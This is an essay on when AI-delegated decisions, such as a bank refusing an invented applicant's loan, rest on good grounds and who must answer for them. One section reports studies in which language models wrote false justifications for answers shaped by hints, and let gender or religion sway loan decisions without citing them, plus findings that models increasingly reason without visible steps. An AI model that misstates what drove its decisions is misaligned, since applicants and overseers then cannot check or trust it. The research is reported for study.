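# What justifies requirements for warrant and accountability in delegated AI decisions

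## Delegation, warrant and accountability

A delegated AI decision is one that a person or organisation has the power to make but lets an AI system make, or in practice settle. That person or organisation is the delegator, and the person the decision is about is the decision subject. Lending is a standard example. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), a paper that draws on administrative law for guidance on delegating to AI, lists credit, bail, child protection and tenancy among the decisions that researchers have studied from this perspective.

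Many laws and ethical codes place two requirements on decisions delegated to AI. Warrant requires that the decision rest on good grounds. Accountability requires someone to explain and justify the decision to someone else, and to face consequences if the explanation falls short. Discussions of "responsible AI" tend to conflate the two, although a delegator can meet either one and fail the other.

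### The loan case

In an invented case, Ana, a self-employed electrician, applies to her bank for a loan to buy a van. Until last year, a loan officer would have read her application. Now the bank lets an AI system decide, using a model it bought from a supplier and adjusted on its own records of past loans. The system processes her application form, credit history and two years of account data, and refuses the loan. Ana gets a letter that states the outcome but gives no reasons.

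The refusal raises three separate questions: whether it rested on good grounds, who must answer for it (the manager who bought the system, the supplier, or the bank as a whole), and to whom they must answer (Ana, the bank's board, a regulator, or a court). Ana probably cares most about the grounds, since she wants the van, but she cannot examine them unless somebody has to answer to her. The bank may report on the system to its board every week without telling her anything.

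The case for these requirements partly anticipates a kind of delegation that is still uncommon, at least in Britain. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, surveyed 196 firms in 2026, and 86% reported using AI. Fewer than 10% expected AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, to take high-impact decisions such as approving customer outcomes, according to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, a figure based on the 105 firms that answered the full survey (Legal 500, *AI In Financial Services*, 2026). The regulators expect this to change. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, an official study of AI in retail finance, describes the central shift as one from occasional activity led by people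 to continuous, delegated services.

### Degrees of delegation

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegation in the full sense assigns authority and responsibility as well as work, and so brings accountability with it. A bank that lets a system refuse Ana a loan has given it the power to make a decision about her, whereas using a spreadsheet to add up her debts only passes on a calculation.

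Engineers have long graded the ground between those two. The researchers Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for remote-controlled work under the sea, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) places at the start of a line of such scales. A recent one, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), has five levels and names each after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. For decisions about people, four degrees are enough:

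- Advice: the system supplies information, say an estimate of Ana's monthly outgoings, and a loan officer decides.
- Recommendation: the system proposes an outcome ("refuse"), and the officer decides whether to adopt it.
- Decision subject to approval: the system decides, and the outcome takes effect once the officer approves it.
- Autonomous decision: the outcome takes effect without anyone looking at it.

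However, a system that officially only recommends can still settle the decision. Suppose the bank requires a loan officer to sign every refusal. She handles 240 files in an eight-hour day, or two minutes each. She sees the recommendation but not the account data, and in a year she has never departed from it. She would sign a grant if the system's output changed from "refuse" to "grant" while Ana's file stayed the same, and changing the file without changing the output would make no difference to what she signs. The outcome depends on the system and not on her, so the bank has in effect delegated the decision to the system.

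An officer's record of agreeing with the system proves little by itself. If she reads every file with care and agrees every time because the system happened to be right, she still makes the decisions herself. The test is whether she would have noticed a mistake that the file could reveal, and acted on it. For that she needs the knowledge to judge the case, the information, the authority to change the outcome, and enough time to use them. Human review means reconsideration by a person who has all four.

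*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" as a problem to solve at its approver level. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, warns that keeping a human "in the loop" is no cure-all, because people tend to trust machines' judgements too readily. In the British survey, most agents formally only recommend and leave the decision to humans, but how much is delegated in practice depends on what the humans do with the recommendations.

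### Warrant

Warrant means grounds good enough to justify making a decision, or relying on the system that made it. Warrant does not depend on the decision turning out to be right. The bank may have excellent grounds for refusing Ana even if she would have repaid every instalment, which nobody will find out once it has refused her. It may also refuse her on worthless grounds and still be right, because she would have defaulted.

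In the loan case, warrant can apply to the refusal, the system, or the bank's choice to delegate. The refusal has warrant if the facts about Ana support it under defensible lending criteria, for instance because the repayments would exceed what she has left each month. The system has warrant if it is reliable enough across the applications it handles, which leaves open how many errors are too many, and for whom. The choice to delegate has warrant if the bank had good reason to hand these decisions to this system, for example because it tested the system on its own customers, compared it with its loan officers, and can catch and undo mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues similarly say that anyone delegating a task needs stricter controls when results are hard to check or effects are hard to reverse.

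Even a very reliable system can make an unsound decision. Suppose the agency that supplies credit histories has merged Ana's record with that of another woman of the same name, who has defaulted twice. The system may process the record exactly as it should, but its refusal is based on someone else's debts. A bank can also delegate without warrant to an excellent system, for example if it bought the system because of a sales presentation and only later tests showed that it worked well. If the bank answers Ana's complaint by citing its system's overall accuracy, it gives her some evidence that the refusal was sound. That evidence no longer supports the refusal once she points to the merged record.

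People can also disagree about what "good enough" requires. Lechterman imagines a credit-rating algorithm that widens access to credit, curbs capricious loan officers and reduces defaults, as its designers intended, but still treats certain people unfairly. Someone who judges the algorithm by its results will find its use warranted, while someone who judges it by how it treats each applicant will not.

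"Warrant" also has a narrower use. In *When disclosure rules are not enough*, which is about scholars who work with AI, Mirończuk (2026) defines "authorial warrant" as a contributor's capacity to understand, justify and defend a claim. A contributor does not gain that capacity by approving the final text. Warrant in this sense belongs to a person, so nobody at the bank has it for a refusal that nobody there can explain. In the wider sense, the bank might still have warrant based on test results. Whether test results can provide warrant is one of the main disputes about opaque systems, so it should not be settled by definition.

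### Accountability

Accountability is a much looser word in ordinary use. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of it. Work on AI often starts from the definition that the public administration scholar Mark Bovens gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). *Follow the Norm* (2026), a paper on the reasons language models give for their outputs, is one example. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

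Suppose Ana takes her refusal to a financial ombudsman, an official who handles customers' complaints. The bank is the actor and the ombudsman is the forum. The account is the bank's explanation and justification of what it did, and the standard is whatever the ombudsman judges it by, perhaps a rule that lenders must treat applicants fairly. The consequence might be an order to reconsider, or bad publicity. Bovens does not list a standard among his seven elements, although passing judgement presupposes one. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, make it explicit under the question "according to what?".

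The definition excludes much that is often called accountability. If the bank publishes technical documents about its system, it becomes more transparent, but it has not yet accounted to anyone, because no particular forum examines the documents and can press the bank for more. An explanation that the bank is free to withhold does not qualify either. Novelli and colleagues remark that an actor accountable only to itself is not accountable.

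Could the AI system be the actor? Lechterman reports an argument by Floridi and Sanders that an AI system can be accountable without being responsible, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. That drops the account, which is the centre of the definition above. It also leaves out much of what makes accountability work on people. A human operator who expects to answer for a choice has a reason to take care beforehand, whereas for an AI system the response happens around it, as *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) puts the contrast. Cranefield and Oren set out what software agents would need in order to give accounts and demand them, but they present this as a research agenda. For now the actor in Ana's case has to be the bank, the supplier or someone who works for them. (Whether this leaves a "responsibility gap", a harm for which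 nobody can fairly take the blame, is a separate matter.)

Answerability is the duty, within accountability, to give reasons when asked, whether or not blame follows. Writers disagree about how far it can stand alone. Bovens holds that without possible consequences there is only a "non-committal provision of information". By contrast, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2014) argues in *Accountability* that people who act on someone's behalf owe an account even of impeccable conduct, and even when nobody is thinking of dismissing them. If reasons are only a step towards a penalty, Ana has little claim to them when the bank has done nothing wrong, but if answerability matters in its own right, she may have a claim to reasons even for a sound refusal.

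### Forensic and agent accountability

Waldron's main distinction is between two kinds of accountability that differ in the source of the obligation. Forensic accountability is a person's liability to have their actions assessed, by a court or something like one, under an existing standard. Agent accountability is a duty that an agent owes to a principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. ("Agent" here is the legal term and does not refer to AI agents.) For example, an estate agent buying a house for a client must tell the client what he has done so far, in terms the client can follow, and cannot leave the client to find out. The client also chooses the basis on which to judge him and may dismiss him.

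Lechterman applies the distinction to AI using two everyday relationships. A noisy neighbour is accountable under local ordinances and common decency, regardless of what anyone has agreed to. An employee is accountable to an employer under a contract, and the employer may find the work unsatisfactory even if it has wronged nobody. Confusion arises when people argue about accountability with different relationships in mind. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which political scientists have found highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly accountable to the people its decisions affect. Its defenders have agent accountability in mind, while its critics are thinking of forensic accountability. An AI system and the people who run it can likewise be accountable to those who authorise them but hardly accountable to those they affect.

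Ana's bank fits the pattern. Its managers run the lending system on the bank's behalf and must account for it to the board on the board's terms, perhaps profit and default rates. Ana is not a principal, because she did not appoint the bank to decide for her and cannot dismiss it. If the bank must answer for how it treated her, it must do so under general standards, such as a law against discrimination or a moral norm of fair dealing.

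On Waldron's account, forensic accountability is owed to the law and not really to any person, so it can explain why a court may examine the refusal but not why Ana herself should get reasons. Lechterman makes the stronger claim that people whom AI treats adversely may demand an account and seek redress, but this needs a separate argument. If a public agency refused Ana a benefit, however, she would be both a decision subject and one of the principals, because officials in a democracy act on behalf of citizens and, Waldron thinks, owe an account to them individually as well as to the people as a whole.

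### Where warrant and accountability come apart

Suppose first that Ana's finances support the refusal, because after rent and existing debts she could not meet the repayments. When she asks why the bank turned her down, the branch tells her that the system decides and that staff cannot comment. The system's supplier deals only with banks. No regulator or court in her country takes such complaints, and the bank's board has never asked about the system. The refusal has warrant, but nobody is accountable for it. Although a careful loan officer would also have refused her, Ana has arguably still lost something, because she cannot tell this refusal from a mistaken one.

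In the case of the merged credit record, Ana complains to the ombudsman, and the bank's head of lending has to appear. He explains how the two records became one and admits that the bank had no check for it. The ombudsman finds against the bank, which pays Ana compensation and reopens her application. Every part of accountability is present, but the original refusal still had no warrant. Accountability can lead the bank to correct a bad decision, but it cannot give that decision good grounds after the fact. It also doesn't guarantee that people are held to a decent standard. Lechterman observes that software engineers may be perfectly accountable to superiors who want profit at any social cost.

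An argument for one requirement may therefore not support the other. If all that mattered were avoiding mistaken refusals, the bank would have done nothing wrong in Ana's case by ignoring her questions, since its refusal was sound. Anyone who thinks the bank did do something wrong needs a reason that does not depend on the refusal being a mistake.

Suppose, finally, that Ana's country passes a law requiring the bank to test its system, give her reasons and name a manager who answers to a regulator. The law may have created these duties, made explicit duties the bank already had, or made a real but vague duty definite. The answer affects what the bank owed Ana before the law passed, what banks owe in countries without such a law, and what those who draft the law should try to do.

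## When relying on an AI decision is warranted

Nobody at Ana's bank can explain why its system refused her, but the bank has test results for the system. Writers on opaque AI disagree about whether such results can warrant a refusal. According to the reliability account, they can, because people may act on a system's outputs without knowing how it reached them once it has performed well enough in proper tests. On the reason-giving account, a decision lacks warrant until someone can give the reasons for it in a form that other people can check.

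The theory of knowledge contains an older version of this disagreement. Externalists think a reliable process can justify a belief even if the believer doesn't know how it works, while internalists think the believer must be able to state their grounds. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, applies the distinction to machine learning, where models that people can read directly suit the internalist. Warrant for a refusal requires more than a justified belief, though, since the bank might justifiably believe that Ana is a poor risk and still lack good enough grounds for turning her down. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, separates the two for this reason, and considers only the question of when people may use an opaque system where mistakes have serious consequences.

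### Tested reliability

The best argument for the reliability account comes from medicine. Doctors have often used treatments that worked before anyone understood why. The bioethicist Alex John London argues that where such understanding is missing, choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one harms patients, because some go undiagnosed and others have unnecessary tests. The same could hold for lending. If an opaque system would refuse 950 creditworthy applicants and an explainable one would refuse 1,200, a bank that chose the explainable system would deny loans to 250 more creditworthy people for the sake of explanations.

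London's argument only works where accuracy and explainability conflict, and the studies that Buijsman cites found no clear trade-off between them. If a readable model is as accurate as an opaque one, the argument gives the bank no reason to choose the opaque one.

Some defenders of the account also require more than good test results. Durán and Jongsma, who call their version computational reliabilism, consider how people specified, coded and maintained the algorithm, and what experts know about the subject. Buijsman gives the example of a system that rates criminality from photographs of faces. It might pass a technical test but still fail their standard, because experts know that facial structure does not indicate criminality. This makes the account more plausible, but it also means that some reasons matter again, because somebody has to judge that the inputs make sense as grounds for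 the decision, even if nobody can trace how the system reached a particular output.

### Robbins's case against requiring explanations

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues against requiring AI systems as such to be explicable, meaning able to supply the considerations behind their outputs. He thinks the requirement applies to decisions rather than to whoever or whatever makes them. He demands an explanation if his daughter hits her brother, but nothing is wrong if she suddenly starts dancing and cannot say why, and nobody concludes that children in general must be explicable.

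A general requirement would also rule out useful systems. Robbins describes one that listens to emergency calls and flags voice patterns associated with cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, against 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. He thinks that accuracy is all that matters here, because a missed case leaves the caller no worse off than before. (He concedes in a footnote that operators might stop listening for cardiac arrests that the system has not flagged, in which case it could do harm after all.)

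Robbins's remaining argument is a catch-22, which he illustrates with a loan decision. Suppose the bank's system did give reasons. A human checker would overturn a refusal if the reason were that the applicant was short and lived in the wrong neighbourhood, but accept it if the reason were a high ratio of debt to savings. To do this, she must already know which considerations are acceptable, and Robbins thinks the bank could then write those considerations into an ordinary program and do without machine learning.

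The catch seems weaker than he suggests. A lender can know that income, rent and existing debts are acceptable considerations without knowing how much each should count for an electrician whose income varies from month to month. Machine learning can estimate those weights from past loans. The checker could then use her list to reject bad grounds, but not to replace the model. However, she would need test results to confirm that the weights were right.

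Robbins's argument gives Ana's bank little support. He names declining a loan as a decision that requires an explanation, and concludes that opaque machine learning should not make such decisions.

### Reasons that others can check

A track record cannot show whether a particular decision is good. In another example from Robbins, the best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge inside a patient, and a nurse asks why. Saying that she is the best in the world does not answer the question. Her record was a reason to expect good decisions from her, but it does not help anyone judge this one. Her reasons would help, because another person could compare them with the facts of the case. Reasons also help people judge what to expect from later decisions. Nobody should rely on the advice of a chess player who picked the best move because it made the board look balanced.

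The best argument for the reason-giving account is that others can assess an explanation when they decide whether to agree with a decision. Buijsman uses this point to answer the usual objection that people explain themselves poorly, so it is unfair to ask more of machines. A loan officer may dislike an applicant and cite debt ratios afterwards, but others can still assess that explanation. This seems right, though it makes her stated reasons valuable as claims to check and not as a record of her thinking.

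He also has an argument that defenders of the reliability account must take seriously, because it appeals to their own standard of good outcomes. An accurate system does not guarantee good outcomes when a person decides whether to follow it. In one experiment he reports, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those working alone were right 55.5% of the time, and those who saw the output of a system that was 86% accurate were right 53.9% of the time. When those who saw the output disagreed with it, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases.

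Trusting an AI too much also does damage. In a study of 181 professional recruiters who each assessed 44 job candidates, those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. They spent less time on each candidate and clicked on fewer items. In another experiment, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and they kept relying on it after its accuracy fell.

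These studies provide stronger evidence that accuracy alone is not enough than that explanations would fix the problem. Buijsman admits that common explanation methods, such as scores for how much each input mattered, have improved people's decisions little or not at all. He thinks this is because they don't produce real understanding, and he points to a few studies in which explanations designed for the task did reduce overreliance. He also accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results, the argument from outcomes no longer counts against it. A bank that lets its system decide alone could add that nobody is relying on the system's advice who might become inattentive, as a recruiter might. But the bank would still have to find and correct the system's mistakes, which is harder when nobody knows why they happened.

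### The loan case in numbers

Suppose 10,000 people apply to the bank and 500 of them would default. The system flags 80% of those who would default and 10% of those who would repay, and the bank refuses everyone the system flags.

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan granted | 8,550 | 100 | 8,650 |
| Loan refused | 950 | 400 | 1,350 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

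The system is right about 8,550 good borrowers and 400 bad ones, or 89.5% of applicants. But of the 1,350 people it refuses, 950 would have repaid, which is about 70%. That share is so high because good borrowers outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1, so the 10% of good borrowers it refuses outnumber the 80% of bad ones it refuses. If the bank answers Ana's complaint by saying the system is 89.5% accurate, it gives her a figure for all applicants, but she wants to know about the refused ones.

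Accuracy is a poor guide for the bank as well. If it simply lent to everybody, it would be right 95% of the time. It uses the system because mistakes differ in cost. Let G be what the bank gains from a loan that the borrower repays, L what it loses on a default, and p the applicant's probability of defaulting. If the bank lends, its expected return is

(1 − p)G − pL.

If it refuses, it gets nothing. Refusing is therefore better for the bank when (1 − p)G < pL, which rearranges to

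p > G/(G + L).

With G = 100 and L = 900, the threshold is 100/1,000, or 10%. A flagged applicant has a default risk of 400/1,350, or about 30%. The bank would lose about 196 on average for each flagged applicant it lent to, so for the bank, the refusals are warranted. Using the system earns the bank 765,000, compared with 500,000 from lending to everyone, even though lending to everyone would be more accurate.

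That conclusion leaves out Ana's interests. Suppose a good borrower who is wrongly refused loses H, perhaps from work she can't do without a van. If we count her loss as well as the bank's, the threshold rises to (G + H)/(G + H + L), and at a risk of 30% lending becomes the better choice once H exceeds about 279. Defaulting would hurt Ana too, and counting that harm would lower the threshold. A private lender can reasonably say that it has no duty to lend at a loss, however much the refusal harms her, but a public agency that refused someone a benefit could hardly say that only its own budget counted.

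The 30% figure is also an average and may not fit Ana. Suppose the 1,350 refused applicants include 750 with a default risk of 8% and 600 with a risk of about 57%. The totals in the table stay the same, but the 750 fall below the bank's threshold, so it would make money by lending to them. If Ana is one of them, refusing her was a mistake even by the bank's own standard. Whether she belongs to that group depends on which people the bank compares her with, and overall accuracy doesn't determine the right comparison.

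### Statistical evidence and a decision about one person

Philosophers of law have long disputed a similar problem. In a standard example, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 bought tickets, and the organiser sues a spectator for the price of entry with no other evidence against him. It is slightly more likely than not that he didn't buy a ticket, which is normally all a civil court requires. Still, it seems wrong to make him pay.

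One explanation is that the ticket figures would be the same even if this man had bought a ticket. A witness who saw him climb the fence might be mistaken, but she would probably not have said so if he had come in through the gate. On this view, a decision against a person needs evidence that depends on what that person did, and a stronger statistic can't replace it. Opponents answer that a witness's word is only as reliable as witnesses are in general, which is another statistic. A court that accepted witnesses who were right 80% of the time but rejected statistics that were right 99% of the time would make more mistakes, some of them against innocent people.

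The bank's case against Ana is weaker than the organiser's case against the spectator because a flagged applicant will more likely than not repay, so the bank cannot defend the refusal as a finding that she will default. But the refusal is easier to justify in another respect, because the bank need only say that a 30% risk is more than it will accept, whereas a judgment against the spectator accuses him of something. Any forecast about Ana also has to draw on other people's loans, since no one can have witnessed a default that has not happened.

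In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) accept that evidence about a population can support a forecast about an individual, but deny that a system's overall success is enough. They argue that the institution must also justify the group it compares the individual with, the information it uses to compare them and how it interprets the result. Someone can match the group on every recorded feature but differ in an unrecorded one, such as a maintenance contract that Ana signed last week. The paper also raises the moral concern that a person's own conduct and capacity to change count for less when other people's histories decide her opportunities.

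This suggests a difference between two refusals where the risk of default is the same. If the bank refuses Ana because the repayments exceed what she has left each month, the decision would change if her finances did. If it refuses her because self-employed people in her district often default, she could double her savings and still be refused. The first refusal is much easier to defend to her, although the distinction isn't sharp, since a monthly shortfall also predicts default only because it did so for earlier borrowers.

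So the refusal can be warranted towards Ana as well as for the bank, provided the bank has her facts right, compares her with the right people, and takes account of what is particular to her. The bank is then warranted in refusing to take a risk, but not in claiming that she will default, still less that she is careless with money.

### The validity case

Mukundan and colleagues build on this kind of reasoning to propose to regulators that any institution making consequential decisions with AI should prepare a "validity case", a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim on which a decision relies. The institution would have to substantiate each claim, rely on it only as far as the evidence supports, and provide for effective challenge and correction.

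Their main example is an employer whose model predicts which recruits will stay for a year. Managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence and want to reject low scorers automatically. Their plan assumes that low scorers are less likely to stay, that they lack diligence, and that rejecting them would improve recruitment. Good evidence for the first assumption does not support the other two. Ana's bank is in a similar position if its staff call her unreliable because of a low score.

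To support even its forecast, the bank would have to say what counts as a default (one late payment or three, for example) and how it knows the outcomes. The table includes what the 1,350 refused applicants would have done, but a real bank sees repayments only from people it lent to, so it cannot tell from its own records how many sound applicants it turns away. Mukundan and colleagues make the same point about employers, who see the performance of only the people they hired. The bank could find out by lending to a random sample of the applicants its system would refuse, at some cost. Without such a test, the reliability account has little evidence about refused applicants, which is the evidence Ana most needs.

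The judgement of character has a deeper problem. Suppose Ana's account shows several late payments. She may be careless, or her customers may pay her late. Mukundan and colleagues show why collecting more records of the same kind cannot distinguish between these explanations. Let p(o) be the distribution of the observed records and q(z | o) any rule that connects those records to a hidden trait z. The product p(o)q(z | o) fits the records perfectly, whichever rule one chooses. The forecast may still hold, since late payments can predict default for either reason, but the claim about Ana's character needs evidence of another kind.

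The duty to limit reliance requires different actions depending on what the institution finds. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it. If the claim makes sense but the evidence is insufficient, the institution must gather more, narrow the use or postpone it. If the evidence supports only a limited use, only that use is permitted. The bank, for instance, might have enough evidence to use the score to decide which files a loan officer reads first, but not to refuse applicants. If a material assumption turns out to be false, the institution must suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) recommends a similar approach for AI agents, called "justified delegation".

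Under the duty of challenge and correction, Ana would not have to prove that she would have repaid, which nobody can prove. She could attack the comparison instead, by pointing to the other woman's defaults in her file or producing the new contract, and a reviewer would need the power to disregard the output. (Whether she has a moral right to an explanation is a separate question.)

The proposal draws on both accounts of warrant. It requires someone to give reasons for relying on the system for a particular purpose and with particular people, but it does not require anyone to understand how the model works internally. It also allows that a randomised trial can show an opaque system to be beneficial. Mukundan and colleagues set no universal accuracy threshold, so much depends on the assessors. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether validity cases improve decisions, and that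 a completed template proves nothing by itself.

### Does warrant pass from the system to the delegator?

Even on the reliability account, the bank needs its own grounds for thinking the supplier's system is reliable for the bank's customers. Mukundan and colleagues accordingly make the provider responsible for showing what the system can do and where it fails, and the institution using it responsible for justifying the local use and the decision policy.

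The bank can take over at most the system's estimate and needs its own justification for refusing a loan, because part of the warrant for a refusal comes from outside the system. The system estimates that people like Ana default 30% of the time. Whether to refuse her on that estimate depends on G and L, which are facts about the bank's business, and on how much weight, if any, the bank gives to Ana's loss. A bank with G = 400 and L = 600 would have a threshold of 40% and would lend to her on the same estimate.

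Mirończuk's account of authorial warrant, the capacity to understand, justify and defend a claim, suggests a stricter test. He separates routine delegation, such as formatting, from cognitive delegation, in which someone uses a model's output as a basis for a substantive choice. Cognitive delegation is permissible if the person evaluates the output in a way that suits the task. She need not be able to produce the output from scratch, but she must be able to reconstruct the reasoning and defend the resulting claim without treating the output as sufficient justification. She needs to be able to do this only for claims in her own contribution.

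If this account is extended from scholarship to banking, the refusal of Ana's loan would count as cognitive delegation. The testing team could hold warrant for the error rates, the head of lending for the threshold, and a loan officer for the figures in Ana's file. But there may be nobody who can defend the claim that the flag fits Ana. If the only defence is that the system flagged her, warrant in this sense has not passed to anybody.

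The standard may be too demanding for some of what banks do. A scholar asks readers to believe a claim, so she should be able to defend it. But a bank that declines a risk might rely on a tested instrument, as a pilot relies on an altimeter. The standard seems more appropriate when the bank makes claims about Ana herself, such as that she cannot afford the van.

Buijsman's solution largely avoids the need for warrant to pass. He recommends keeping opaque systems away from the content of the final decision, and describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays straightforward claims. Employees assess all the others without AI, so a person can explain every rejection. Ana's bank could do the same by granting the 8,650 unflagged applications and sending the other 1,350 to loan officers who do not see a score. If officers previously spent two minutes on each of the 10,000 files, they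 could now spend almost 15 minutes on each file in the same total time.

Under this arrangement, tested reliability is enough to warrant approvals, which few applicants will contest, and refusals come with reasons. But an officer working alone may predict default less accurately than the system. She may also guess why a file was sent to her and start by assuming she should refuse it.

### Whether written reasoning shows how a model decided

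Language models can write out reasons for their decisions. If the bank's system were a language model, it could produce a page on Ana's debts and income before refusing her. Many models generate such text, called a chain of thought, before answering. On the reason-giving account, whether this text warrants relying on the decision depends largely on whether it reveals what actually led to the answer.

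In April 2025 the AI company Anthropic added hints to exam-style questions and checked whether models mentioned a hint when it had changed their answer. Its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

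However, leaving out a hint is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems. Exame also reports on a July 2026 paper in which Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed on other measures of faithfulness.

An experiment on lending is more directly relevant to Ana. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 2,500 synthetic loan applications in pairs of versions that differed in one feature, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. They looked for features that shifted decisions but that the models cited in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. Five of the seven models favoured women in this way, by 1.5 to 3 percentage points, and two favoured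 applicants who wrote formally.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair, one sentence about religion turned a refusal into an approval. The written reasoning described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the refusal and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval.

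The effects are small, and Arcuschin and colleagues warn that some of their edits may have changed more than the intended feature. They use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair. The models also date from 2025, but there is little reason to expect the problem to go away in newer ones. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). According to a Chinese news report on the findings, models can now solve harder problems without writing out the steps (凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026). When a model can reach an answer without written steps, any steps it does write are weaker evidence of how it got there.

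Software that explains other kinds of model after the fact has similar problems. Oh cites a proof that popular methods for scoring the influence of each input can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. He still defends using such methods in science, because researchers can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it. A rejected applicant has no means of running such tests.

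A written reason can justify a refusal that it did not cause. If Ana's repayments exceed her spare income, that is a good reason to refuse her, whatever happened inside the model. But if two versions of a file show the same debt ratio and the system refuses one and approves the other, the ratio cannot explain the difference, and a reviewer who read only one version would not notice the problem. The bank would have to check the stated reason against Ana's records, then change features that should not matter and see whether the decision changes. Even a delegator who accepts the reason-giving account needs to test the system to know how far to trust its stated reasons.

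## What is owed to the person decided about

If the bank has good grounds for refusing Ana a loan and can show them to its board, it doesn't necessarily owe her an explanation as well. A shop that stops stocking a customer's favourite tea need not tell her why, however good its reasons. Anyone who thinks Ana is entitled to an explanation has to say how refusing a loan differs from no longer stocking a tea, and what an explanation would give her that a correct decision would not.

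### The argument from self-advocacy

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) gives the most developed answer. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. Such limits are a burden, so a right must pass three tests. It must protect an important and widespread interest that faces a real threat. It must protect that interest better than the alternatives would. And the burden must be tolerable, meaning that nobody, including the decision-makers who bear it, could reasonably reject the arrangement.

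The interest is what she calls "informed self-advocacy", a group of abilities that let people put their interests and values to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution. One is representation, such as having some input into the rules. Another is agency, the ability to learn the rules and plan one's life around them, as someone does who spends years gaining the qualifications for a post. The last is accountability, which here means people's ability to get mistakes and unfair treatment put right. Agency depends on accountability, because Ana has little reason to spend two years building up a credit history if a clerical error can wipe it out and nobody will correct it.

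Vredenburgh illustrates this with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without telling him the charge. He cannot contest the verdict, and he could not have avoided it by obeying the rules, since he never learns what they are. The proceedings would be illegitimate even if he were guilty, which suggests that people can have a valid complaint about opacity even when the decision is correct.

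The argument applies only to institutions that are hierarchical and non-voluntary, so not every decision-maker owes people protection for this interest. In a hierarchy, some people have authority over others, and knowledge of the rules and the facts is scattered among many people, so those at the top can abuse their power and may know little about the interests of those below. An institution is non-voluntary, in her sense, if it exercises coercive power that people cannot escape or distributes goods so important that people cannot realistically opt out.

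Private firms can meet both conditions, and this is how the bank differs from the tea shop. People cannot simply do without lenders in a society where they need credit to carry out their plans. The effect of a refusal also depends on the market. If five lenders judge Ana by different criteria, one refusal leaves her with four other chances, but if all five use the same supplier's model, she will probably be refused five times.

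Opacity threatens the interest, and algorithms are only one source of it. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model for evaluating teachers, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. The officials in Kafka's fiction also leave people without explanations, though they use no computers, so Vredenburgh's argument applies to human bureaucracies as well.

### What the explanation must contain

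Vredenburgh determines what the right covers by asking what information people need for self-advocacy. She concludes that they need the relevant rule and two kinds of explanation. She does not include the decision-maker's motives.

A normative explanation gives the main reasons for the rule, or for applying it in this case. People need it for representation and accountability. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked the public to comment on repealing its net neutrality rules. If it had asked only whether internet providers should treat all data equally, most people could not have given a useful answer, because they would not have known which considerations mattered.

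A causal explanation tells people what they can do to get the outcome they want. For loan decisions, Vredenburgh wants this to include information about what causes people in general to repay loans. Many proposals for explaining AI decisions instead describe the model, for instance by telling Ana that she would have got the loan with a little more in savings. One of Vredenburgh's reasons is that people who know only which proxies a system responds to may change the proxies and nothing else. For example, a university can rise in a ranking by building a gym without doing much for its students' welfare.

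For Ana, the letter might say that the bank refuses anyone whose repayments would exceed half of what they have left each month, and anyone with two defaults in the past three years, because such borrowers often cannot keep up repayments after a bad month. It might add that self-employed borrowers who keep two months' costs in reserve repay more reliably. In the case of the merged credit record, Ana would know at once from a letter citing two defaults that something was wrong. But the advice about reserves is only worth following if the bank's system takes reserves into account. Otherwise she could save for a year, become a safer borrower and be refused again.

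### The Behm case

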